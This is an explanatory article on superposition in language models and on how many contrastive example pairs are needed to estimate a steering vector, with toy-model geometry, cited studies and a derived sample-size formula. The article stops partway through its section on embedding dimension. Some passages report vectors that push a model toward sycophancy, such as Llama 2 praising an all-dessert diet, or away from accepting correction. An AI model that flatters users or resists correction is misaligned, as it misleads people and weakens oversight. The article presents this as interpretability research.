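# Superposition in language models and how many examples are needed to steer a concept

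## What superposition and steering vectors are

Superposition occurs when a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it runs, so that its output shows more or less of a concept, such as more flattery or fewer refusals. Developers usually estimate the vector from example texts. They may need more examples to estimate a concept's vector accurately if the model packs its concepts closely together.

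### Activations and embedding dimension

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. One can treat the activation as a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per number. Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back, so a running total passes from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this total the residual stream. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) compare studying the residual stream to analysing the intermediate memory of a program. Their survey covers representation engineering, the practice of changing a model's behaviour by editing such internal states.

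The embedding dimension, or width, is how many numbers an activation in the residual stream contains. The usual symbol is d, and 4,096 is a common value in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Here the term always means the width of the hidden state inside the language model being steered. Separate text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for search, also have an embedding dimension, which is a different quantity.

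### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, has its own direction in activation space. Course notes from Northeastern University give the strength of a concept as the dot product a · u, where a is an activation and u is the concept's direction. The dot product is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. Adding a positive multiple of u to the activation should then raise the strength of the concept.

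The early evidence came from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, collect later evidence, such as simple linear classifiers that recover parts of speech and named entities from activations. They distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, from a strong form, that all of them are, and judge the weak form much better supported. Among the known exceptions, Wehner and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week laid out in a circle. A "concept" in the everyday sense may also cover a small group of features rather than one. For a concept that does have a direction, the hypothesis implies that steering is a matter of estimating that direction well.

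*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the number of features a model must represent. A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so in superposition some features have overlapping directions. A reading along one feature's direction then also picks up the overlapping features present in the same input, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as interference.

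### Contrastive activation addition

Methods for making a steering vector differ mainly in how many contrasting examples they use, where in the model they read activations, and whether they transform the result further, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). The simplest, activation addition, takes one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one activation from the other. Research on sample size most often starts from contrastive activation addition, which uses many pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) and tested it on Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta.

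Their examples are multiple-choice questions. One concerns corrigibility, the readiness of an AI system to accept correction. It asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak with more slang and less formality. Option A is "Yes, I consent to this change" and option B is "No, I don't consent to this change". The question is made into two texts that both contain the full question and both options, but one ends with the letter A and the other with B. Since A is the corrigible answer, the text ending in A is the positive example and the text ending in B is the negative one. Together they form a contrastive pair, two inputs meant to differ only in the target concept.

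The developer runs the model on each text and records the activation at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Subtracting the negative activation from the positive one leaves a vector of d numbers. Everything before the letter is identical in the two texts, so much of what the activations share (the topic of slang, the format of the question) cancels. The developer then repeats this for n different questions about corrigibility and takes the average:

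v = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻), summed over the pairs i = 1, …, n

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative activations of pair i. The vector v is called the difference in means because it equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones.

At run time the developer picks a number λ, the multiplier or steering strength, and replaces the activation h at the chosen layer by

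h′ = h + λv

at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive λ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. The model's weights stay as they were; Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the whole intervention as adding a learned bias to the residual stream. It is cheap, too. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on a single graphics processor to produce a vector.

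In one demonstration, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal. With a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) added, Llama 2 7B generates praise for the idea at λ = 2 and an explanation of why the diet is unhealthy at λ = −2. The measured effects varied by behaviour. On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility, the 13-billion-parameter chat model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at λ = 1 and 0.45 at λ = −1. For sycophancy the figures were 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56, so adding the vector did not increase the behaviour on this test. Using a larger multiplier is not a simple fix, because it lowers the quality of the generated text.

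A single subtraction yields a direction, but averaging over many pairs can cancel differences unrelated to the concept. The difference vector from the slang question, for example, contains corrigibility, but also the differences between the letters A and B and between saying yes and saying no. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by letter, whatever the answer meant. Suppose c is the part of a difference that comes from corrigibility and l the part that comes from ending in A rather than B. The difference is c + l when the corrigible answer is A and c − l when it is B, so the average of the two is c. Wehner and colleagues therefore advise randomising the order of the options.

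Agreement is harder to balance because it depends on how people phrase the questions. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair about power-seeking in which the power-seeking answer also begins with "Yes". A vector from that pair alone would share some content with a vector from the slang pair, although power-seeking and corrigibility are quite different behaviours. Only questions where the power-seeking answer is "No" can cancel the shared content.

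### Measuring steerability

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compares how well vectors work using steerability, a measure from earlier work. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For each test question, the logit of the undesired answer is subtracted from the logit of the desired answer. This difference is averaged over the test questions at several values of λ, and steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the averages. A slope of 1 means that raising λ by one unit adds 1 to the average logit difference. For a question that behaves like the average, this multiplies the odds of the desired answer over the undesired one by about 2.7. A slope near zero means that the vector has almost no effect on the average difference, and a negative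 slope means that it shifts the model toward the undesired answer.

The test behind these figures uses multiple-choice answers, and Bartoszcze and colleagues report a comparison in which such tests overstated how well steering works in open-ended writing. Steerability also measures how far the model moves, not whether the vector captures only the intended concept. Bartoszcze and colleagues give the example of a truthfulness vector built from a dataset in which the true statements are mostly simple sentences. This vector might steer the model towards simple sentences, and if those also score well on the test, the slope will look good.

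The cosine similarity between the estimated vector and the concept's true direction would directly measure how clean the vector is. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Nobody knows the true direction in a real language model, so researchers can compute this similarity only in artificial settings where they chose the direction.

### The conjecture about crowding

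Bartoszcze and colleagues list methods that use anywhere from a single contrastive pair to 10,000 contrastive examples. Wehner and colleagues report that most of the papers they surveyed used between 100 and 1,000 samples, but they found no general recommendation, since the number needed depends on the model, the target concept and the method.

Superposition may explain why the number of contrastive examples needed to steer a concept might vary from model to model. The conjecture is that the more concepts share the available dimensions, the more examples it takes to isolate any one of them. If so, 100 pairs might produce a clean vector in one model but a vector badly contaminated by other concepts in another.

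The premises of this conjecture are easier to find in print than the conjecture itself. The closest statement comes from Bhattarai and Alhanai, who write that even when a concept has a linear direction, an estimate of that direction from a limited number of contrastive examples can pick up other hidden features that appear alongside the concept in those examples. They present this as a way superposition can hurt steering, but they do not claim that crowded models need more examples.

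The other premise is that averaging removes contamination. Panickssery and colleagues give this as their reason for using hundreds of varied pairs instead of one, and Hao and colleagues similarly expect a large sample to average out noise and unrelated features. *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the same argument for a related method that uses gradients instead of activations. A single prompt and completion carries vocabulary and meaning specific to that text, and only the part that recurs across pairs belongs to the concept. Together, the two premises make it natural to conjecture that more overlap requires more pairs, because each pair contains more contamination to average away.

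The inference is less secure than it looks. Averaging removes only what varies from pair to pair. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of means can encode topic, writing style or length when the dataset does not balance them, and a thousand pairs with the same imbalance will reproduce it. Wehner and colleagues treat interference from superposition as a source of side effects, because pushing along one concept's direction also moves the concepts that overlap with it. That would happen even with a perfectly estimated vector, so it is not a reason to collect more examples. Bartoszcze and colleagues, writing about models that combine text with images or video, name the high dimensionality of the feature space as an obstacle to finding meaningful directions. Under the conjecture, extra dimensions should instead help by giving concepts more room.

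"Crowded" can refer to the number of features the model represents per dimension, how close a feature's nearest neighbours are in direction, or the number of features active in a given input, usually written k. These quantities need not rise and fall together. A model may be able to represent an enormous number of features while a short multiple-choice question activates only a small fraction of them. A feature that is absent from both texts of a pair adds nothing to their difference, no matter how close its direction is to that of the target concept.

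## How many concepts fit in a given number of dimensions

A space of d dimensions can hold far more than d directions if they only need to be almost perpendicular. Using the extra directions causes interference, so they help a network only if the interference harms its performance less than leaving features out would.

### Why networks let features overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this trade-off in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of N numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the list by a matrix W, which compresses it into d numbers, with d smaller than N:

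h = Wx

Each column of W is one feature's direction, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. A second step reconstructs the list from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature's direction. The bias b shifts each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

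With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the trained network stored depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without ReLU did not benefit from storing more features than it had dimensions at any sparsity.

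Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example that can be worked through by hand, in which two features, x₁ and x₂, share one dimension. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The first has direction +1 and the second −1, so the single stored number is h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second.

| Features present | Stored number h | Reconstruction |
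|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Neither |
| First only | 1 | First only |
| Second only | −1 | Second only |
| Both | 0 | Neither (wrong) |

When two features share one dimension, errors occur only if both are present. If each is present independently with probability p, this happens with probability p² and gets both features wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing the first feature exactly and always reporting the second as absent has an expected squared error of p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is present 1% of the time, the expected error is 0.0002 for sharing and 0.01 for dropping one, a fifty-fold difference.

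This gain depends on ReLU. In this example, the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Taking a difference in means only adds and subtracts activations, so the resulting steering vector still includes interference that a later layer could filter out.

The pentagon also needs the bias. Each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one feature is active at strength 1, ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' positive readings. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

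Filtering fails when too many features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, maps to the same point as a salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two of the three colours can be active, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

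Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their findings would generalise to real networks. The polygons in particular may be specific to small examples. The geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where one can calculate the overlaps directly, carries over more easily.

### How much random directions overlap

Suppose a model places its features' directions at random in d dimensions. The cosine between two of them is a sum of d small products with random signs, which mostly cancel. Its average is 0 and its typical size is

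1/√d

Some pairs overlap more than this by chance. If a direction has N others around it, its largest overlap with any of them is approximately

√(2 ln N / d)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives both quantities for three common widths. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192.

| Width d | Typical overlap | Largest, 100,000 others | Largest, 1 billion others | Largest, 10 trillion others |
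|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.085 |

Ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions therefore overlap less than 100,000 directions in 768 dimensions. The approximation is slightly high, but a more exact calculation gives about 0.08 and 0.16, which preserves the comparison. Ten trillion is a generous upper limit on the number of concepts, since it allows roughly one for every token in a typical training run. The number of directions has little effect because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Going from 100,000 to ten trillion directions multiplies the largest overlap by only 1.6, while doubling the number of dimensions divides it by 1.4.

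Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random would not reduce the average overlap much. Shi and colleagues review a result from frame theory that the average squared cosine between pairs of N directions in d dimensions is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). When N is much larger than d, this bound is almost exactly 1/d, which is the average for random directions.

Careful arrangement can reduce the largest overlap more, relative to random placement, when the number of directions is moderate. In an equiangular tight frame, all pairs have the same overlap, close to 1/√d. Such a frame can contain at most d(d + 1)/2 directions, or about 8.4 million at a width of 4,096. That many random directions would have a largest overlap of about 0.09, compared with 0.016 in a perfect frame. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that the most frequent features in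 trained toy networks usually came closer to such a frame than random directions do. For far larger collections, no arrangement can do much better than random placement, according to a 2003 theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon cited in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026).

### Three meanings of concept density

Pairwise overlaps are only part of the problem, because an activation usually contains several features at once and each adds to the interference. With k active features of strength 1 and random directions, each contribution has a typical size of 1/√d and a random sign. Together they amount to about

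√(k/d)

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) derives a more general version for the toy model. The variance of the interference is the product of k, the average squared strength of an active feature, and the average squared overlap. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap approaches 1/d, so the variance no longer depends on the total number of features.

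A model can therefore be crowded, or have a high concept density, in one of the three senses but not in another. The table compares four hypothetical models with random directions.

| Stored features | Width d | Features per dimension | Largest overlap | Active features k | Typical interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 768 | 130 | 0.17 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 130 | 0.17 | 200 | 0.51 |
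| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 1.2 billion | 0.085 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 1.2 billion | 0.085 | 200 | 0.16 |

With 20 active features per input, the larger model has over nine million times as many features per dimension as the smaller one, yet its nearest neighbours are half as close and its interference is less than a third as large. Raising the number of active features from 20 to 200 triples the interference in either model without changing any feature's direction. Training can also move two related features closer together, which increases their overlap without changing the number of features per dimension or the number active per input.

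For the conjecture about crowding, this means that how contaminated an activation is depends much more on the number of concepts active in the example texts than on the number the model stores.

Guo and colleagues trained toy networks on 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions but still left some out. Above a critical width, the networks represented every feature. In theory, this width is proportional to k ln(N/k), where N is the total number of features and k is the average number active. For these networks, k ln(N/k) is about 265, before multiplying by a constant of order one. Doubling the total number of features would raise it to about 300, while doubling the number active would raise it to about 460.

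The requirement is stricter if a simple linear reading has to work for every possible combination of active features. Garg and colleagues proved that the width must then grow almost with the square of k. One can see roughly why from the overlap formula. If k features are active and the total error must stay below ε, it is enough that no overlap exceeds ε/k. Setting √(2 ln N / d) equal to ε/k gives

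d = 2k² ln N / ε²

For a million features, with ten active and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 11,000 dimensions, more than most models in this field have. The formula describes one construction that is sufficient, but Garg and colleagues also proved that the nearly quadratic growth is unavoidable for any construction.

Such guarantees cover the worst case, in which all the interference pushes the same way. Ivanitskiy and colleagues compared this with random combinations of features, using a ReLU readout that only has to identify which features are present. For suitable sets of directions, the readout works with up to about d/ln N active features in random combinations, but only about √d in the worst case, where d is the width and N is the number of stored features. At a width of 4,096 with a million stored features, the limits are roughly 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors.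 The random case is probably the better guide to contrastive prompts, because they are ordinary texts not designed to maximise interference. It is still optimistic, because the features in a real text are not a random selection.

### Evidence from real language models

Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each token has a row of d numbers, which they treated as the direction of one feature. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All the rows had lengths well above zero, so the models represented every token even though the vocabulary was much larger than d.

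More than d nonzero directions can't all be orthogonal in d dimensions, so a model with more tokens than dimensions must have some superposition. The size of the overlaps is more informative than their existence. Liu and colleagues found that the average squared cosine between rows fell roughly in proportion to 1/d as models got wider, as it would if the directions were spread out evenly. They did not fit a line to the data because it was too noisy.

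They also used superposition to explain why wider models predict text better. In their toy networks, an active feature adds an error to another feature's reading in proportion to their overlap. The squared error is then proportional to 1/d, where d is the width, so doubling the width should halve this part of the loss (the prediction error that training minimises). To test this, they trained toy networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, and fitted the loss to 1/d^α, where α = 1 means the loss is inversely proportional to width. When the networks stored all the features, α was between 0.89 and 1.01 for three quite different distributions of feature frequency. When the training procedure discouraged overlap, the result depended heavily on the distribution.

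For the real models, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/d^α, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and test dataset. The fit gave α = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred a similar value, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

An exponent near 1 fits the superposition account, but other causes could produce it. Wider models in these families are usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the loss due to depth may fall at a similar rate. A follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), predicts that one part of the loss falls inversely with width and another inversely with depth. Results from the Pythia models matched both predictions, but the models span too narrow a range of sizes for the evidence on width to be as strong as the evidence on training time.

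Shi and colleagues point out that the fit uses tokens as features and covers only the head, not the intermediate layers. In their view, the results support one interpretation of the head but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. This is a serious gap for steering, because developers usually add vectors at intermediate layers and target concepts, such as sycophancy, that no single token represents.

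Sparse autoencoders provide evidence about a middle layer. They are separate networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, but on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

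Neither the millions of stored directions nor the hundreds of active ones are a direct count of the model's features. About 65% of the largest dictionary's entries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Training penalises activity, which lowers the number of active entries, and the dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. These problems are still unlikely to account for such a large gap between the two numbers. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 300 equally strong active features would cause a typical interference of 0.27. That is more than twice the largest overlap among ten trillion random directions at the same width, so the combined interference from many weak overlaps can exceed that from one close neighbour.

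### Why related concepts cluster

All these estimates assume that directions are random and that active features are unrelated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied toy networks whose features tend to occur together, and found that interference can then be useful. If texts about dogs often mention pets, for example, a positive overlap between the two directions lets each feature strengthen the reading of the other, usually correctly. ReLU still filters out false positives. The networks arranged features by which ones were active together, producing clusters of related meanings and circular layouts like those in real language models. Such arrangements were more common in networks trained with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can take opposite directions with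 little harm.

A concept's nearest neighbour is therefore likely to be a related concept, with a much higher cosine than the table of random overlaps suggests. Frequency also matters, since rarer features overlapped more than common ones in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues. Activations may vary mainly within fewer dimensions than the model's width, and the formulas would then need that smaller number.

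Clustering also changes how interference adds up. Suppose ten active features each overlap with the target by 0.2 in magnitude. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the total interference is typically about 0.6. If the features are all related to the target and overlap with it positively, the total is 2, twice the reading the target itself would give at strength 1.

Features can sometimes still be read cleanly when their directions are closely aligned. Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy", two features whose directions overlap. A probe, the direction used to read a feature, can be perpendicular to the "happy" direction and still respond fully to "cat". Linear reading only requires each probe to avoid the other features' directions.

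A difference in means estimates the direction in which a concept changes the activation, which may not be the best direction for reading the concept from the activation. The true directions of two related concepts may have a high cosine similarity, so a high cosine similarity between their steering vectors is not by itself evidence that either vector is contaminated.

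## Calculating how many contrastive pairs a concept needs

The number of pairs a concept needs depends on how far the concept moves an activation relative to the effect of all other differences between the two texts in a pair. The calculation below estimates this number by treating activations as sums of features and applying standard statistics of averages. It is an original derivation, not a published formula for steering vectors, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions.

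### Signal and noise in a pair difference

One pair would be enough in an ideal dataset, where every positive activation equals its negative counterpart plus the same constant vector. Im and Li (2025) describe this case in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Every pair's difference is then that vector, so averaging more pairs gives the same result. For datasets in general, they prove that the true average difference is the constant shift from negative to positive activations that minimizes average squared error. A developer with n pairs can only estimate that average.

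The toy model of superposition suggests where the estimation error comes from. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the feature's strength, then subtracting the negative activation cancels every feature that is equally strong in both texts. The target concept remains, along with any other features that happen to differ:

xᵢ = D u + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is a unit vector in the concept's true direction, and D is the gap, the average distance the concept moves the activation. The noise eᵢ is the sum of the other features' directions, each multiplied by a coefficient that varies from pair to pair. For instance, agreement has a positive coefficient in the slang question and a negative one in any question where the corrigible answer begins with "No". The model assumes these coefficients average to zero over all the pairs a developer might have written.

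Two quantities summarise the noise. The total variance T is the average squared length of eᵢ, which equals the sum of the variances of its d coordinates. The noise ratio R compares it with the squared gap:

R = T / D²

If D is 2 and T is 100, then R is 25, and the noise in a typical pair is five times as long as the signal. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves R unchanged, so R can be compared between models whose activations differ in size.

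### From the noise ratio to a number of pairs

Averaging n pair differences gives

v = D u + ē

where ē is the average of the noise terms. Its expected squared length is T/n. To see why, expand the squared length of the sum e₁ + … + eₙ. The n terms that multiply a noise vector by itself contribute T each, and the terms that multiply two different noise vectors average to zero because the pairs are independent. The sum is nT, and dividing it by n² gives T/n. As *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) notes, this holds for any distribution that has a mean and a covariance matrix, so the noise need not follow a bell curve.

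If the noise is spread over many directions, almost all of ē is perpendicular to u. The squared length of v is then about D² + T/n, of which D² lies along the true direction. The squared cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction is therefore approximately

cos² ≈ D² / (D² + T/n) = n / (n + R)

Solving for n gives the number of pairs needed to reach a cosine of c:

n = R c² / (1 − c²)

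In the example with D = 2 and T = 100, averaging 100 pairs leaves an error of squared length 1, so the squared cosine is 4/5 and the cosine is 0.89. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 takes about 4.3R pairs, and reaching 0.95 takes about 9.3R.

| Noise ratio R | Cosine from one pair | Pairs for 0.8 | Pairs for 0.9 | Pairs for 0.95 | Pairs for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 18 | 43 | 93 | 493 |
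| 25 | 0.20 | 44 | 107 | 231 | 1,231 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 178 | 426 | 926 | 4,925 |

At a cosine of 0.9, the unwanted part of the vector is still 48% as long as the part along the target. At 0.95 it is 33% as long, and at 0.99 it is 14%. Halving the length of the unwanted part always takes four times as many pairs.

*Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale in Probabilistic Contrastive Learning?* (2026), a paper on another subject, derives an identity of the same form. The mean of n independent vectors of length 1, whose true average has length A, has an expected squared length of A² + (1 − A²)/n. This applies when a developer rescales every pair difference to length 1 before averaging, with A as the average cosine between a single difference and the true direction. The noise ratio is then (1 − A²)/A². Average cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give noise ratios of 10, 24 and 99, so pairs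 can agree quite poorly with one another and still yield a good vector after a few hundred examples.

In an unscaled difference in means, the component along the target concept's direction u averages D regardless of the number of pairs. Adding pairs shrinks only the rest of the vector, so the whole vector should get shorter as the dataset grows. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found that the raw activation difference in Llama 3.1 8B fell as they added examples, but steering improved. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, and vectors from larger ones tolerated higher strengths before the text became incoherent. The model predicts this too, because multiplying a noisy vector by λ also multiplies the noise.

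The damage from very small samples is consistent with this account. With R = 25, a vector from one pair is about five times as long as the target shift it contains, and nearly all of its length is noise. When Hao and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B at strength 2, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 30.7% with a vector from one pair, 8.9% with two pairs and 4.8% with three. With five or more pairs, the score was slightly above the unsteered score. Some noise is evidently harmless to this model, since a five-pair vector would still be mostly noise at R = 25.

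At the other end of the range, Hao and colleagues found almost no difference between vectors from 160 examples and vectors from the full training set, which was five times as large. For R = 25, the formula gives cosines of 0.93 and 0.98, a difference that a test of answer choices could easily miss.

Braun's results help show which rows of the table are realistic. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions to compute vectors from random subsets of pairs, then compared each with the vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

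These figures are somewhat flattering, because the 500-pair vector has its own error and includes the pairs in the subset. Under the model, the cosine between the mean of n pairs and the mean of all N pairs is about

√((1 + R/N) / (1 + R/n))

Setting this to 0.95 with n = 150 and N = 500 gives a noise ratio of R ≈ 24. Most of the datasets would then have R below about 24, and their 150-pair vectors would have a cosine of at least 0.93 with the true average difference. Braun also found that vectors stabilised with fewer pairs in datasets where the individual pairs' differences pointed in more similar directions. In the model, R determines both how closely these differences agree and how quickly the vector stabilises.

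### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula depends on five assumptions:

- The concept has one direction. The gap may vary from pair to pair, in which case D is its average. Variation along u changes the length of the vector but does not turn it.
- Every other feature's coefficient averages to zero, which rules out features that are more common in the positive texts than in the negative ones.
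- The pairs are independent draws from one population, and the developer wants the concept as it appears in that population.
- The noise has a finite variance, and a few extreme pairs do not dominate it.
- The noise is spread over many directions.

Pairs are often not independent, because developers build many datasets by combining a few templates. Bas and Novak wrote five prompts to elicit each behaviour and five to elicit its opposite, then combined each prompt with 20 questions. That gives 100 positive and 100 negative examples, but only five wordings on each side. Suppose the wording accounts for a fifth of T and the rest varies independently over 100 pairs. The wording then contributes 0.2T/5 to the error and the rest contributes 0.8T/100, for a total of 0.048T. About 21 independent pairs would give the same error. Adding more questions could not bring the error below 0.04T, the error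 from 25 independent pairs, but adding more wordings could.

The formula overestimates how many pairs are needed when unwanted features are deliberately balanced. If the positive answer is A in exactly 50 of 100 pairs, the letter's effect cancels completely. Choosing the order by coin flip would typically leave ten more of one letter than the other, and the average would retain a tenth of the letter's effect. A developer who knows about an unwanted feature can remove it from T by balancing it exactly, which requires no extra pairs.

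The last two assumptions determine how far a particular sample may stray from the average result. For noise that follows a normal distribution, *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* gives a bound on the error that holds with probability 1 − δ:

‖ē‖ ≤ √(T/n) + √(2 λ_max ln(1/δ) / n)

Here λ_max is the variance along the noisiest direction. If the noise is spread equally over 100 directions, the error is at most 24% longer than √(T/n) in 95% of samples. If all the noise lies along one direction, the same bound is about 3.4 times √(T/n), so a dataset with one large uncontrolled feature can produce a much better or worse vector than the formula predicts. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme pairs are common, the plain average may be a poor estimator, and the same work reviews alternatives such as trimming the extremes before averaging.

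### The effect of concept density

Superposition enters the formula only through T. If the other features' directions have length 1, and their coefficients are independent with an average of zero, then

T = Σⱼ E[bⱼ²]

where bⱼ is the coefficient of feature j in a pair difference. For q features that differ between the two texts, with an average squared strength of s², this is simply

T = q s²

The number of contrastive pairs a concept needs depends on how many features differ in each pair, not on how many the model can represent in total. A model with ten trillion stored features needs the same number of pairs as one with 100,000 if equally many features differ in each pair.

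The overlaps between directions do not appear either, because they make the noise longer in some pairs and shorter in others without changing its average squared length. For example, two unwanted features might have a cosine of 0.5 between them and each be present at strength 1 with a random sign. Their sum has a squared length of 3 when the signs match and 1 when they differ, so the average is 2, the same as for perpendicular features.

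An unwanted feature that overlaps with the target does not increase the error in direction as long as its coefficients average to zero. If its cosine to the target is 0.2, 4% of its squared length lies along the target direction u, where it can only make the vector longer or shorter. The remaining 96% can turn the vector, compared with 100% for a perpendicular feature. A feature close to the target is a serious problem when it occurs more often in one class than the other, because averaging does not remove the resulting error.

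The number of pairs needed can depend heavily on how many features differ between the two texts in a pair. Suppose that each text activates 300 features, in line with the dictionary counts from Claude 3 Sonnet, and that every feature is as strong as the target gap. If the two texts share no features, 600 differ, R is 600, and a cosine of 0.9 takes about 2,560 pairs. If they share 270 features at equal strength, only 60 differ and about 256 pairs are enough. Matching the texts this closely improves the vector as much as collecting ten times as many pairs. Strengthening the contrast also helps, because doubling D divides R by four.

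Bhattarai and Alhanai use a related signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the difference in means by the sum of the total variances of the positive and negative activations. When the positive and negative texts are unrelated and the sample is large, this ratio is close to 1/R. For matched pairs, it overstates the noise because it includes variation in topic and format that subtracting one activation from the other cancels.

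The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the coefficients are independent. Related features, such as dogs and pets, tend to occur together and to overlap positively. Suppose ten unwanted features always appear together with the same sign, and each pair of them has a cosine of 0.2. Their total variance is 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28, instead of 10. With a target gap of 1, the number of contrastive pairs needed for a cosine of 0.9 rises from 43 to 119. Overlap can therefore increase the number of pairs needed, provided that the overlapping features also vary together across the pairs. This claim is narrower than the original conjecture, and a developer could test it by varying the dog texts so that some do not mention pets.

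### The effect of embedding dimension

The embedding dimension d does not appear in the formula, so its effect depends on how T and D change with width, and different assumptions about this lead to opposite predictions.

One possibility is that each coordinate of the activation has a fixed amount of noise. If its variance is σ², then T = dσ², and a wider model needs proportionally more pairs to reach the same cosine. *SMI* (2026) makes this assumption for language-model embeddings of medical concepts. Its signal-to-noise ratio for two concepts divides the distance between them by

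σ √(d (1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ))

where nᵢ and nⱼ reflect how often each concept occurs. For rare, finely distinguished concepts in many dimensions, the noise swamps the difference in meaning. The prediction requires the distance between the concepts to stay the same as d grows. If the signal in each coordinate also stays at a fixed size, then D² grows with d as well, R does not change, and the extra pairs are unnecessary.

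The additive feature model gives no reason for noise to grow with width. If the same q features differ in each pair at the same strengths, then T = qs² at any width and d drops out of the cosine. This is consistent with the earlier result that k active features cause a typical interference of √(k/d), which falls with width, because that result describes a reading along one direction. The cosine depends on the total noise in all d directions, and multiplying a variance of k/d by d gives k.

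Width does affect how much of the error falls on any one unrelated concept. If ē is spread evenly over d dimensions, its component along a given direction has a typical size of

√(T / (n d))

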